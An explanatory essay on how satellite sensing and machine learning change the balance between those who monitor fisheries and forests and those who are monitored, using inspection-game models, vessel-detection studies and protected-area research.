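# Does AI monitoring favor the watchers or the watched in resource disputes?

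## Who watches whom in a resource dispute, and what has AI added?

Resource monitoring means gathering evidence of who fishes, logs, mines or draws water, where, and how much. For most of the twentieth century that evidence came from inspectors, patrol boats and logbooks, and large parts of the ocean and the tropical forests went almost unobserved. Satellites and ship transponders now cover much of both, and machine learning, software that learns patterns from examples, sorts the data. On 9 July 2026 police from Tuvalu, a Pacific island state, boarded a Chinese longliner (a ship that fishes with long lines of baited hooks) that was working at night in Tuvaluan waters without navigation lights. Its transponder was broadcasting a position near the equator, far outside Tuvalu's jurisdiction, according to *Chinese Longliner Arrested in Tuvalu Over Suspected Illegal Fishing Activity* (2026) by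 Sea Shepherd, the conservation group that supplied the ship from which the police made the arrest.

### Finders and hiders, weak and strong

Whether better sensing favors those who look over those who hide is a separate question from whether it favors weak parties over strong ones. If radar satellites found every fishing boat on Earth, those looking would have won, but a ministry might still use the images to push poor fishers off a stretch of coast. Hiding can also help the weaker side. Selby reports in *Tuvalu deploys conservation NGO to arrest Chinese longliner* that the patrol ship off Tuvalu had concealed its position in the hope that the longliner's crew would think it was in Fiji.

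The watcher is the party that gathers evidence of resource use, and the watched is the party whose use the evidence concerns. Either can be the weaker one, where strength means money, ships, lawyers and political leverage relative to the other side. Role and strength together give four combinations.

| | Weak watched | Strong watched |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak watcher** | An Indigenous community and a small logging company cutting on its land | A poor coastal state and a distant-water fleet, one that fishes far from its home ports |
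| **Strong watcher** | A state and its own smallholders or small-scale fishers | A great power and its rival |

Tuvalu belongs in the top right cell. It has 750,000 square kilometers of sea to police, according to PMN News' *Tuvalu detains Chinese fishing vessel accused of hiding its location*, and cyclones destroyed its only patrol boat in 2023. The Indigenous community belongs in the left column if the company is a firm with two trucks, and in the right column if the company is a multinational.

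Gabon uses satellite monitoring both as the weaker party and as the stronger one. In July 2026 its inspectors and navy arrested three industrial trawlers inside a marine reserve, after analysts at Global Fishing Watch, a non-profit that tracks vessels from satellite data, told them where to search. In that case Gabon was the weaker party, watching a foreign-linked fleet. Global Fishing Watch also supports Gabon's effort to improve its oversight of small-scale fishing with satellite technology, where the state is much stronger than the fishers it watches. The satellites may be the same in both cases, so the hardware alone doesn't determine which side has more power.

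When both parties are strong, finding a boat may be a minor part of the dispute. In February 2026, during a diplomatic row over Taiwan, Japan's fisheries agency seized a Chinese fishing boat after its captain refused to stop for an inspection. China called on Japan to respect the crew's rights, and Japan released the captain a day after arresting him, according to AFP's *Japan releases arrested Chinese fishing boat captain* (2026).

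### The detection chain

The detection chain has five steps, leading from a sensor to a consequence. First, a sensor must observe the right place at the right time. Then a person or program must detect the boat or the clearing in the data. The remaining steps are identifying the boat, attributing it to an owner who can be held responsible, and responding with a patrol, a fine, a prosecution or a protest.

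The Tuvalu case passed through all of them. Police trackers were already watching the vessel when they noticed that its signal gave a latitude on the equator and a longitude that, Selby writes, does not exist. Boarding the vessel established its identity. The ship was already on the register of the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission, which manages the region's tuna fisheries. Its entry, *LURONGYUANYU138*, lists a hull number, a length of 38.36 meters and the owner, Shan Dong Lidao Oceanic Technology Company Limited. Inspectors found that the ship's regional fishing authorization had expired and saw the crew throw sharks overboard that were not recorded in the logbook. They took the ship to the port of Funafuti, and in late July Tuvalu had yet to decide whether to press charges.

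The steps multiply. Write the chance that an offense ends in a consequence as

*P* = *p*(observe) × *p*(detect) × *p*(identify) × *p*(attribute) × *p*(respond),

where each factor is the chance that a step succeeds once the earlier ones have. Suppose the first four succeed nine times in ten and the authorities respond to one case in ten. Then *P* is about 6.6 percent. Perfect detection would raise it only to 7.3 percent, while doubling the response rate would double it. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic explains why a large technical advance at one step can leave offenders almost as safe as before.

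### Sensors that need the watched party's help

Engineers group sensors by whether they need the target's cooperation. *Enhancing Maritime Domain Awareness on Inland Waterways* (2025) classifies two ship-tracking systems, AIS and VMS, as cooperative and treats satellite imagery as an independent check on them.

The Automatic Identification System (AIS) is a radio transponder that broadcasts a ship's identity, position, course and speed. It exists to prevent collisions, but satellites also pick up the signals, which have become the main public source on the movements of fishing fleets. Unlike satellite images, AIS gives a ship's name and a nearly continuous track. However, crews can switch it off or feed it false positions, and many boats are not required to carry it. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024) also describes coastal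 blind spots where satellites receive the signals poorly, and governments that restrict the data from receivers on land. Even boats that keep AIS on can leave sparse tracks. In US coastal data for January 2024, *Pairing AIS with RF* (Grimm, Jongman and colleagues, 2026) found that 75 percent of fishing vessels used Class B transponders, which transmit less often than the Class A sets on 99 percent of cargo ships.

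A vessel monitoring system (VMS) is a tracking unit that reports a fishing boat's position to a government, usually in confidence. It covers boats the government licenses and misses foreign boats that never applied for a license. The public and neighboring states cannot see the data unless the government publishes it, as Indonesia, Peru, Chile and Costa Rica do. Once public, the data can help the people it tracks. In Human Rights Watch's *Annotated satellite image and photograph* (2026), investigators used VMS data from the Ecuadorian Navy to reconstruct the last known track of a boat that burned after an attack in March 2026.

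### Sensors that do not

Satellite radar (synthetic aperture radar) sends microwave pulses toward the surface and records the echoes. Metal hulls reflect strongly, so they show up as bright dots on a dark sea, even at night and through cloud. The images show a vessel's position and rough length but not its name. Paolo and colleagues used images from the European Sentinel-1 satellites, and their software detected more than 70 percent of 25-meter vessels and more than 90 percent of those 50 meters or longer, but few boats under 15 meters. A boat could also enter, fish and leave between passes, because the two satellites together passed over a given stretch of coast roughly every six days, and one of them stopped working in December 2021.

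Optical satellites record reflected sunlight, as a camera does, so they cannot detect boats at night or under cloud. Their images can show a boat's shape and color and, when sharpest, what kind of boat it is. Global Fishing Watch uses optical images from the company Planet, with pixels three meters across, to look for the more than two million small fishing boats that rarely carry AIS. A boat five to ten meters long covers only a few of these pixels, and *Ask Global Fishing Watch* (Vargas Poulsen, 2026) explains that detection software easily confuses it with sun glint, whitecaps or another boat's wake.

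Radio-frequency detection uses satellites to pick up signals from a ship's radar and communications equipment, in any weather and at any hour. Grimm and colleagues put the accuracy of one commercial service at about one kilometer under good conditions, with roughly three hours between observations. The signal can characterize a particular transmitter but not identify the ship carrying it, and a ship with several devices may produce several detections. The method works even if the crew is dishonest, but only while some of this equipment is switched on.

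Near-real-time forest alerts apply the same approach on land. Software compares each new satellite image of a patch of forest with earlier ones and issues an alert within days or weeks if trees have disappeared. Brazil's DETER system sends rapid alerts to enforcers, while its PRODES system measures forest loss once a year. An alert gives a place, an approximate date and an area, but investigators need other sources to find out who did the cutting and whether they had a permit. Alerts also often miss the removal of single trees beneath a closed canopy. Cloud delays alerts that use optical images but affects radar much less. Watchers have a large advantage on land because a clearing stays where it is, so investigators can compare it with permits and land registers weeks later, when a boat would have gone.

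Cooperative systems such as AIS supply detailed information about those who comply, while non-cooperative ones such as radar supply sparse information about nearly everyone large enough to detect. Much of their value comes from comparing them, which reveals untracked vessels that appear on radar without a matching AIS signal. About three-quarters of the world's industrial fishing vessels are untracked. A missing signal is only a lead, however. ESA's *Sentinel-1 and AI reveal 75% of fishing vessels not tracked* points out that the law does not require every boat to broadcast, and Paolo and colleagues add that many untracked cargo and energy ships in Asia were in areas of poor reception, so they may have been broadcasting.

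### What machine learning does at each step

Machine learning has changed detection most, because the obstacle there was the volume of images. Paolo and colleagues classified more than 67 million image tiles, which would take a person just over two years at one tile a second without stopping. They trained neural networks, a type of machine-learning model, to find objects at sea (over 97 percent accuracy), estimate their length, and separate fishing vessels from others (over 90 percent). Errors at that rate do little harm to a world map of fishing, but they matter more in a case against one ship, where a wrong label could be the only evidence.

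AI contributes less at the observing step, and part of that contribution is still at the design stage. In allAfrica's *Illegal Fishing Is Thriving in African Waters* (2026), Wanjiku Chebet Kanjumba, a doctoral candidate in aerospace engineering, describes a design for 24 satellites over the Somali Basin. A 100-kilogram radar satellite can image for only about 4.5 minutes per orbit, but this produces about 690 gigabytes a day, and the region's ground stations can receive only 120 to 360 of them. The satellite would therefore have to recognize boats itself, discard images of empty sea, and decide within seconds which possible boats to image again in more detail.

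To identify ships detected by satellite, software estimates from a ship's AIS messages where it was when the satellite passed, then looks for a detection at that spot. Grimm and colleagues tested matching methods on simulated radio detections, which they made by adding position errors averaging a kilometer to real cargo-ship tracks. A simple rule that favors the candidate nearest in space and time picked the right ship 90 percent of the time, against 86 percent for the improved version of their probabilistic model. Fishing boats would probably be harder to match because their tracks are sparser. Statistics can help count boats that match no broadcast. *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* corrects its totals for the chance that radar misses a boat of a given length, and estimates that its Indian Ocean study area had 172 non-broadcasting longliners, give or take 30. This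 estimate doesn't identify individual boats that authorities could arrest. Global Fishing Watch's *A Research Roadmap* (2026) describes a newer effort to identify silent ships, using models similar to facial recognition that learn the visual features of individual vessels.

Software also flags odd behavior in vessel tracks. Atlantes, a model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), reads more than five billion position signals a day from nearly 600,000 vessels. NVIDIA's *AI Model Offers Conservationists New Tools to Protect Fisheries, Wildlife at Scale* (2025) reports that it predicts what a vessel is doing with about 80 percent accuracy and can alert authorities within about 15 minutes. About one prediction in five is wrong, so people still have a lot to check. Skylight, the monitoring platform that runs the model, is free, and Ai2's *OlmoEarth's impact* reports users in more than 70 countries,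 so poor states can at least get the analysis.

AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, are the latest addition. Global Fishing Watch has tested agents that scan traffic near marine reserves and flag ships that turn off their transponders, with human analysts reviewing every result. Global Fishing Watch (2026) also announced a partnership with Ai2 in September to bring agents into ocean monitoring. GeekWire reports that Ai2's own agent, Shippy, answers plain-language questions and links each answer to the underlying records so that analysts can verify it. Verification matters because a wrong answer could send a patrol vessel miles in the wrong direction, according to Ai2's *What building Shippy taught us about building agents* (2026).

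Machine learning contributes much less to attribution. A model can recognize a ship without identifying who profits from it, and some owners deliberately hide that information. U.S. Seventh Fleet (2026) lists false registration and shell companies among the tactics of "dark fleet" ships that exploit gaps in maritime governance to avoid accountability. Permits and ownership records have to come from governments, and a model that processes them quickly will also repeat any false entries they contain.

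At the response step, software can shorten the search but do little else. FiskerForum's *Satellite intelligence leads to illegal trawler arrests* (2026) reports that Global Fishing Watch's analysis let a patrol off Gabon concentrate on a fleet of five trawlers instead of searching all the country's waters. According to Sea Shepherd's *Three Industrial Trawlers Arrested Fishing in Marine Protected Area in Gabon* (2026), the patrol ship's own radar then picked up the trawlers, and armed officers boarded them. Even good tracking data changes little if nobody acts on it. Global Fishing Watch gave Mexican park authorities the movement history of the Red Rooster III, a vessel that had frequented the waters around the Revillagigedo reserve for years and had apparently switched off its AIS when approaching the reserve. The ship had never faced sanctions in Mexico, and its only known penalty was a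 $40,000 fine in California in 2018.

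## When does a higher chance of being seen change what people do?

Monitoring protects a fishery or a forest mainly by deterring people from breaking the rules, and secondarily by catching those who do. Whether it deters them depends on what they expect to gain and lose, an idea the economist Gary Becker formalized for crime in general in 1968. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) restates it as a formula in which a crime is worth committing if the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught.

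### The deterrence condition

For a monitored resource it helps to split the chance of being caught into parts. Let *G* be the gain from breaking the rule, *q* the chance that the watcher inspects a given boat or plot, *d* the chance that an inspection detects a violation, *s* the share of detections that the authorities punish, and *F* the penalty. Breaking the rule pays when

*G* > *q* × *d* × *s* × *F*.

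An inspection can be a boarding or a satellite image that somebody analyzes. In the detection chain, *q* covers observation, *d* covers detecting, identifying and attributing, and *s* covers the response. The condition assumes that offenders weigh average gains against average losses and keep the gain even when punished. If inspectors also seize the catch, *F* includes its value. Deterrence depends on the *q* the watched party expects, so a satellite that nobody knows about can catch offenders but can't deter them.

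### The inspection game

The condition treats *q*, the chance of inspection, as a fixed number, like the chance of rain. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, called this the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone. Unlike rain, police respond to what drivers do. The analysis therefore has to derive *q* from the choices of an inspector with its own incentives.

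Game theorists call the resulting model the inspection game. The watched party chooses whether to commit a violation, and the watcher chooses whether to inspect. An inspection costs *c*, and detecting and punishing a violation prevents harm *L*. Each cell gives the watched party's average payoff first, then the watcher's average payoff relative to doing nothing.

| | Watcher inspects | Watcher does not inspect |
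|---|---|---|
| **Watched party violates** | *G* − *dsF*, *dsL* − *c* | *G*, 0 |
| **Watched party complies** | 0, −*c* | 0, 0 |

Suppose that *dsF* is larger than *G*, so crews comply if they are sure to be inspected, and that *dsL* is larger than *c*, so inspecting a known violator is worth the cost. Then no fixed pair of choices is stable. If the watcher inspects every boat, every crew complies. The watcher then finds no violations and stops paying for inspections, so the crews go back to violating and inspection becomes worthwhile again. The only equilibrium is mixed, with each side randomizing at a rate that leaves the other no reason to change.

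The inspection rate comes from the watched party's payoffs. Violating brings *G* − *qdsF* on average and complying brings zero. If the first number is positive everyone violates, and if it is negative nobody does, so a mixture can last only where the two are equal:

*q*∗ = *G* / (*d* × *s* × *F*).

The violation rate comes from the watcher's payoffs in the same way. If a share *v* of the boats violate, an inspection brings *vdsL* − *c* on average, and not inspecting brings zero. Setting them equal gives

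*v*∗ = *c* / (*d* × *s* × *L*).

A larger fine *F* lowers the inspection rate but leaves the violation rate unchanged, which is Tsebelis's best-known result. Crews violate less just after the fine goes up, but the watcher then finds fewer offenses and inspects less, until the smaller risk of a larger fine is again worth taking.

Sensing affects violations because *c* and *d* help determine whether the watcher gains from inspecting. The violation rate *v*∗ is the lowest rate at which inspecting is still worthwhile. When inspection is cheap and accurate, it is worthwhile even if offenders are rare, so violations must fall further before the watcher stops inspecting. Tsebelis concluded that anyone who wants fewer violations should change the monitoring agency's payoffs, and applied the argument to regulated firms as well as drivers.

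### A worked example

In this invented example, a crew gains 100 from a night of illegal fishing, and the fine is 1,000. An inspection costs the watcher 10 and detects a violation one time in five. The authorities punish every detection, and each punished detection prevents harm worth 500. Then *q*∗ = 100 / (0.2 × 1 × 1,000) = 0.5 and *v*∗ = 10 / (0.2 × 1 × 500) = 0.1, so the watcher inspects half the boats and one boat in ten violates. Suppose AI then raises the detection rate *d* to 0.8 and lowers the inspection cost *c* to 5.

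| Case | Inspection rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 10% |
| Fine doubled to 2,000 | 25% | 10% |
| Cheaper inspections only (*c* = 5) | 50% | 5% |
| Sharper detection only (*d* = 0.8) | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Cheaper and sharper | 12.5% | 1.25% |
| Cheaper and sharper, but only 5% of detections punished | 100% | 100% |

In a fleet of 1,000 boats, 100 crews violate the rules at the starting point. Half of them face an inspection and a fifth of those inspections succeed, so the watcher catches about ten violators. With the cheaper and sharper sensors, it catches only one or two. An agency that measured its success by arrests would seem to be failing just as its monitoring began to deter violations.

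In the last row, a violator who is inspected expects to lose 0.8 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 40, less than the gain of 100. Violating is therefore worthwhile even though the watcher inspects everyone, and perfect detection would raise the expected loss only to 50. With these sensors, inspection could deter violations only if the authorities punished more than one in eight detections. The size of the fine also matters again here, because tripling it to 3,000 would raise the expected loss to 120, above the gain, and cut violations from 100 percent to 25 percent.

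Tsebelis found the same threshold in economic sanctions between states. If a sanction costs the target less than it gains from its behavior, the target always continues that behavior. A powerful party may be able to lower *s* with lawyers or diplomatic pressure, and a fine that would ruin the owner of one small boat may be a minor expense for a large company. Better sensing raises *d* for both, but may deter only the small owner. The Red Rooster III, which Mexico never sanctioned, is an example of a low *s*.

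### Objections to the result about fines

Economists objected that incentives do affect behavior. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, argued that Tsebelis's result fails when the policy-maker moves first. They found that when both sides move at once, the result holds only if the choices are discrete, such as inspecting or not inspecting, and the change in payoffs is small. The last row of the table illustrates the second condition, since a fine large enough to cross the threshold does reduce violations.

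A watcher moves first by announcing an inspection rate and keeping to it. In the starting case of the example, committing to inspect 51 percent of boats would make the expected penalty 102, and nobody would violate. With a fine of 2,000, committing to 26 percent would be enough, so a larger fine allows full compliance with fewer inspections. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) reaches a similar conclusion for an inspector with a limited number of visits, which the other side can count. If the inspector can commit to the equilibrium inspection strategy, the other side obeys the law as long as some inspections remain.

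Tsebelis had considered an agency that inspects above the equilibrium rate, and argued that it would want to cut back once violations stopped. The disagreement is therefore about whether a watcher will keep paying for inspections that find nothing. A patrol fleet is an obvious target for budget cuts in a year with few violations. Radar satellites such as Sentinel-1 image the same coasts whether or not anyone is fishing there illegally, and analyzing the images with software costs little. Automated sensing may make a promise to keep looking more believable than it used to be, although a promise to send a patrol boat still depends on funding.

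Two other critics objected to the model's structure in Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990). William Bianco argued that the game should be repeated, Peter Ordeshook argued that it needed more than two players, and Tsebelis defended the original analysis. Repetition seems especially relevant to fisheries, where an agency meets the same fleets every season and can build a reputation. Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, rebuilt the payoffs from empirical studies of criminal justice and found that the severity of punishment may affect offending after all.

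Rauhut and Junker tested the prediction in a laboratory with 196 people, who first earned money in a quiz. In each of 30 rounds, two participants could steal from each other, and two inspectors could each pay to check one of them. A theft earned the thief 5 points and cost the victim 10. The fine was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. The model predicted that the theft rate would be 50 percent under both fines, and that inspections would fall from 83 percent under the lower fine to 20 percent under the higher one. Inspections fell by less than predicted, and theft fell too. Rauhut and Junker attribute the gap to people's limited ability to reason strategically, and conclude that this is why fines deter.

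The prediction relevant to AI held up better. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, gave inspectors stronger incentives in an experiment with 200 people, and theft fell, as the model predicts. Inspections also rose, which the model doesn't predict. Cheaper and more accurate sensors similarly strengthen a watcher's incentives, so this is some evidence for the effect in the table, though the experiment used small sums of money and anonymous players.

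*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025), the newest reply to Tsebelis, drops the assumption that players are rational. Its simulated citizens and inspectors copy peers who do better. In very large populations, crime and inspection rise and fall in cycles, and average crime over a cycle equals the equilibrium rate, so the size of the fine still doesn't affect it. In smaller populations, such as 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, chance eventually ends the cycle. When penalties were very high or barely above the gain from crime, it almost always ended with no criminals left. Intermediate penalties produced that result less often.

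Two features of the simulations limit what they imply for fishing or logging. When inspectors are extremely rare relative to citizens, as they are at sea, the penalty and the gain from crime stop affecting the outcome. Crime also dies out completely only because the simulated citizens just copy one another, so nobody can start offending once no offenders remain, whereas a real crew can take up poaching on its own.

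### False alarms

So far the watcher's only mistake has been missing violations. Detectors also flag people who have done nothing wrong, and the share of alerts that are wrong grows as violations become rarer. In another invented case, there are 10,000 vessels, 1.25 percent of them commit violations, as in the improved example, and a detector flags 80 percent of violators and 5 percent of everyone else. It flags 100 of the 125 violators and 494 of the 9,875 law-abiding vessels, so only 17 percent of its alerts are correct.

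At the original violation rate of 10 percent, the same detector would flag 800 violators and 450 honest vessels, so 64 percent of its alerts would be correct. Successful deterrence therefore makes each alert less likely to be correct. The remedy is to reduce false alarms before trying to catch the remaining violators. At the lower violation rate, cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 percent would make about half the alerts correct. If two sensors had the same error rates and made independent mistakes, requiring both to agree would make 76 percent of alerts correct but miss 20 more violators.

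False alarms weaken deterrence in two ways. Each one that leads to a wasted patrol adds to the cost of inspection, which raises *v*∗. If the authorities also punish people on the strength of false alarms, honesty becomes less attractive. Let *f* be the chance that an inspection wrongly flags an honest boat. Complying now carries an expected loss of *q* × *f* × *s* × *F*, so violating pays when

*G* > *q* × (*d* − *f*) × *s* × *F*.

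A detector that flagged everybody would catch every violator but deter no one, because innocent people would face the same fine as violators. In an experiment from *How policing incentives affect crime, measurement, and justice* (Adamson and Rentschler, 2025), stronger reprimands for officers who punished innocent people reduced wrongful punishments and raised civilians' incomes, but did not change the amount of crime.

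### Finding and hiding as both sides invest more

Violators can also spend money to lower *d*. Suppose a crew in the improved example can pay 20 to hide in a way that cuts the chance of detection from 0.8 to 0.4. Its net gain is then 80, the inspection rate settles at 80 / 400 = 20 percent, and the violation rate doubles from 1.25 to 2.5 percent, still far below the original 10 percent. Because inspections have also become cheaper, hiding would have to lower *d* to 0.1, half its value before AI, to cancel the watcher's whole advantage.

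However, the ability to hide and the ability to find seldom stay the same. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked how the balance between attack and defense changes when both sides invest more. Doubling both budgets often shifts the balance. For example, a wall along half a border is nearly useless because attackers go around it, so a wall along the whole border is worth far more than twice as much.

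In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws, growing investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. A program has *N* flaws, an attacker finds *A* of them at random, and a defender independently finds and repairs *D*. The attacker can expect to have *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N* usable flaws. With ten flaws, the attacker has 1.6 if each side finds two, 2.5 if each finds five, and none if each finds all ten. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that four conditions are enough to produce this pattern. Full coverage of a point must stop attacks there, the defender must eventually be able to cover every point, the attacker must be able to exploit gaps before then, and the attack as a whole must fail if it fails everywhere and succeed to some degree if it gets through anywhere. They doubt that missile defense meets the second condition, since large numbers of interceptors would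 interfere with one another.

A crew trying to fish unseen resembles the attacker, the watcher resembles the defender, and each point is a combination of a place and a night. Suppose crews fish illegally at some of 100 points and the watcher covers some at random. If each side takes 10, about nine illegal trips go unseen. If each takes 50, about 25 do, and if each takes 90, about nine do. So as both sides expand equally toward 50 points, the watcher can improve its coverage every year and still miss more trips. AI helps both sides reach more points, because software that analyzes one image or plans one evasive route can handle thousands more at little extra cost.

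Whether more coverage eventually reduces unseen activity depends on what the watcher is looking for. Radar detects most large steel vessels, so with enough satellites, a fleet of 50-meter ships would have almost nowhere to fish unseen. Radar misses most boats under 15 meters, so they could still fish unseen even if it covered the whole sea. Full coverage is much cheaper on land because clearings don't move, but people can still avoid detection by clearing plots too small for the satellite to register.

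The software model also assumes that no new flaws appear while the two sides search. But people who hide invent new methods, and each one gives the watcher another point to cover. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the defender gains when both sides tend to find the same flaws. Fish have a similar effect at sea because they draw illegal crews and patrols to the same grounds. A crew that knows when a satellite will pass can avoid this overlap by fishing when nobody is watching.

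The watcher can also be the party searching for gaps. A ship that wants to remain anonymous for a whole season has to conceal its AIS track, hull, radio emissions and port visits, and the watcher needs only one of them to identify it. The early gains from investment would therefore go to the watcher, and the ship would benefit later only if it could hide every trace. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, note more generally that one AI system can favor offense in one application and defense in another.

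## How much fishing can satellites and AI see?

The inspection game takes the detection rate *d* as given. Researchers have measured this rate for industrial fishing near coasts by comparing satellite radar images with the positions that many boats broadcast through AIS. If AIS places a boat inside an image and the software finds nothing there, the software has missed it. By this test, the software of Paolo and colleagues found about 80 percent of vessels between 25 and 50 meters long and more than 95 percent of longer ones, but the rate fell steeply below 25 meters. The test assumes that boats that don't broadcast reflect radar as well as those that do.

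### Mapping boats that do not broadcast

Paolo and colleagues mapped industrial activity at sea from Sentinel-1 radar images taken between 2017 and 2021. The images cover only about 15 percent of the ocean, mostly near coasts, but more than three-quarters of industrial activity takes place there.

Finding objects in the images takes fairly simple statistics. An algorithm compares each pixel with the water around it and flags the pixel if

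*x* > *μ* + *nσ*,

where *x* is the pixel's brightness, *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the brightness nearby, and *n* is a threshold. The team set *n* separately for five periods, at values between 14 and 24, so that the algorithm would always find about 60 percent of vessels 15 to 20 meters long. It does worse when ships are less than a kilometer apart, so it probably undercounts tightly packed fleets. A neural network then examined each flagged spot, rejected false detections and estimated the length of the real objects.

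Another network classified vessels as fishing or non-fishing. A 30-meter trawler covers only a pixel or two, too few to show its shape, so the network used the vessel's length and maps of the surrounding area, about 100 kilometers across. The maps showed depth, water temperature, currents, chlorophyll, distance from port and other traffic. Paolo and colleagues trained the network on vessels whose type they knew from AIS, and they expect it to misclassify some fishing boats in places such as Southeast Asia, where much of the fleet is untracked.

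The last step was to match the radar detections to AIS. A ship seldom sends a message at the exact moment of an image, so the team used a year of AIS data, roughly ten billion positions, to map where a ship of a given type and speed is likely to be some minutes before or after a message. Each possible pairing of a ship with a detection then received a score:

score = *p* × *L*<sub>detect</sub> × *L*<sub>match</sub>.

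Here *p* is the probability that the ship was at that spot, *L*<sub>detect</sub> is the probability that radar would have detected it, and *L*<sub>match</sub> measures how well the known and estimated lengths agree. The software accepts the best pairing, removes it and repeats. A cutoff that was too strict would misclassify broadcasting ships as untracked. The team calculated that ships with AIS should have appeared in the images 17 million times, and chose the cutoff that produced 17 million matches. The overall count of untracked vessels is therefore more reliable than any single match.

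On average, about 63,300 vessels were in the imaged waters at any moment, and nearly half of them were fishing vessels. Between 72 and 76 percent of the fishing vessels were untracked, compared with 21 to 30 percent of transport and energy vessels. The ranges depend on the assumed proportion of fishing boats among all vessels. The classifier labels 77 percent of the untracked vessels as fishing boats if that proportion is two-thirds, and 63 percent if it is one-third. Other errors could put the true shares outside these ranges.

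The radar map also gives a different picture of where fishing takes place. AIS data alone suggest that Europe and Asia have similar amounts of industrial fishing, but Asia accounts for 70 percent of the fishing vessels that radar detected. Nearly 30 percent of the detected vessels were in China's exclusive economic zone, the waters where a coastal state controls fishing. In the Mediterranean, AIS data show more than ten times as many fishing hours in the waters of European countries as in those of African countries, while radar found roughly equal numbers of boats in the north and the south.

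### What "untracked" does not prove

The three-quarters figure describes boats present at an average moment, so a boat that spends 300 days a year at sea counts ten times as much as one that spends 30. It doesn't mean that three-quarters of registered boats never broadcast, or that boats not broadcasting are breaking the law.

A boat missing from public data may still be visible to its own government. *Habitat selection differs between social and solitary foraging in a wide-ranging seabird*, a study of gannets, cites a comparison by Shepperson and colleagues in which public AIS signals captured only a quarter of the fishing time recorded by VMS, which reports to governments. In such a fishery, a journalist or neighboring state relying on AIS would see far less than the ministry does.

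A few detections are not boats. Fast vehicles on coastal roads can appear in radar images more than a kilometer from their true position, sometimes in the water. Paolo and colleagues masked the places where this could happen, which removed about 1 percent of detections. To estimate the remaining errors, they counted detections without an AIS signal in quiet waters where AIS works well and treated them all as false, which gave an upper limit of about 2 percent on the error rate.

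The study's estimate of the untracked share leaves out two groups of boats, with opposite effects. Radar misses many vessels 10 to 20 meters long, a range that includes many industrial fishing boats. Small boats are less likely to carry AIS, so counting the missed ones would probably raise the untracked share. Sentinel-1 does not image most of the open ocean, where 60 to 90 percent of fishing vessels use AIS, so including those waters would lower it.

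When and where boats fish is sometimes stronger evidence of illegal fishing than their failure to broadcast their positions. From 2017 to 2019, the waters west of the Korean Peninsula had the highest density of fishing vessels in the world, about 40 per 1,000 square kilometers, and almost none of this activity had been mapped before. The number of vessels peaked each May, during China's ban on fishing in its own waters, and fell by 85 percent when North Korea closed its borders during the pandemic. The pattern suggests that boats were moving to waters where they may have had no right to fish, but it can't identify individual boats.

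### Two studies of protected areas

Governments report that more than 8 percent of the ocean lies in marine protected areas, but critics call many of these "paper parks", protected only on the map. On 24 July 2025, *Science* published two studies that tested the critics' claim with radar and AIS data.

*Little-to-no industrial fishing occurs in fully and highly protected marine areas* (Raynor, Orofino and colleagues, 2025) covers only areas that ban industrial fishing. *Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing* (Seguin, Le Manach and colleagues, 2025) covers coastal protected areas of every kind and groups them by International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) management category.

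| | Raynor and colleagues | Seguin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Areas | 1,380 with a ban, 455 of them in the main radar sample | 6,021 coastal areas, many of which allow fishing |
| Years | 2017–2021 | 2022–2024 |
| Main result | One fishing vessel per 20,000 km² | Industrial fishing in 47% of areas |
| Untracked share of radar detections | Almost 90% | 67% overall, 80% in the strictest category |

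Raynor's team analyzed five billion AIS ship positions and found less than one day of apparent illegal fishing a year in 96 percent of the marine protected areas. It then checked radar in case poachers had switched off their transponders. The density of vessels detected by radar was nine times lower than in unprotected waters. Only seven areas had vessels on more than half of the observed days, according to Beckwith in *Two studies reveal global patterns of industrial fishing across marine protected areas*.

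The studies differ mostly because protected areas have different rules. Raynor told ZME Science that almost two-thirds of the area governments call protected allows industrial fishing, so many of the boats that Seguin and colleagues found were probably breaking no law. The results are easier to compare in hours. One vessel per 20,000 square kilometers, present all year, amounts to 8,760 vessel-hours, or about 0.4 hours per square kilometer. Raynor's *Using AI and Satellites to Track Illegal Fishing in Marine Protected Areas*, published by GIJN, gives 42 vessels per 100,000 square kilometers for unprotected coastal waters, or about 3.7 hours. Seguin and colleagues estimate 4 hours of fishing per square kilometer a year inside protected areas. On these numbers, industrial fishing is about as heavy in the typical protected area as in unprotected coastal waters. The comparison is rough because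 Raynor's vessels may only have been passing through and the studies cover different years.

The 47 percent figure is a weak guide to the amount of fishing, because the more often satellites look at an area, the more likely they are to find at least one boat there. Even Raynor's 455 strictly protected areas do poorly by that measure, since radar found at least one fishing vessel in 75 percent of them over five years. The same effect weakens one argument in UC Santa Barbara's *Satellites show that strictly protected marine areas exclude industrial fishing*. When the team added 183 areas with fewer images, the share with no detections rose from 25 to 42 percent, which the university presents as stronger evidence that fishing is rare. Part of that rise would have occurred however much fishing went on, because satellites had fewer chances to detect a boat in the added areas.

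The high untracked shares are consistent with there being few boats. A crew that enters a closed area has good reason to stay off AIS, so the few boats there are mostly untracked. The untracked share is also a poor guide to how much fishing AIS misses. Two-thirds of Seguin and colleagues' detections were untracked, but including those vessels raised estimated fishing effort by only 28 percent.

University of Montpellier's *Most industrial fishing in marine protected areas goes unmonitored* notes that untracked boats also appear in protected areas of the European Union, where vessels over 15 meters must carry AIS, and treats this as a gap in public oversight. An untracked boat is more suspicious there than in a country with no such rule. But the length estimates of Paolo and colleagues had a typical error of about 22 meters across vessels of all sizes, so radar alone can't establish that a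 particular boat was long enough to need AIS.

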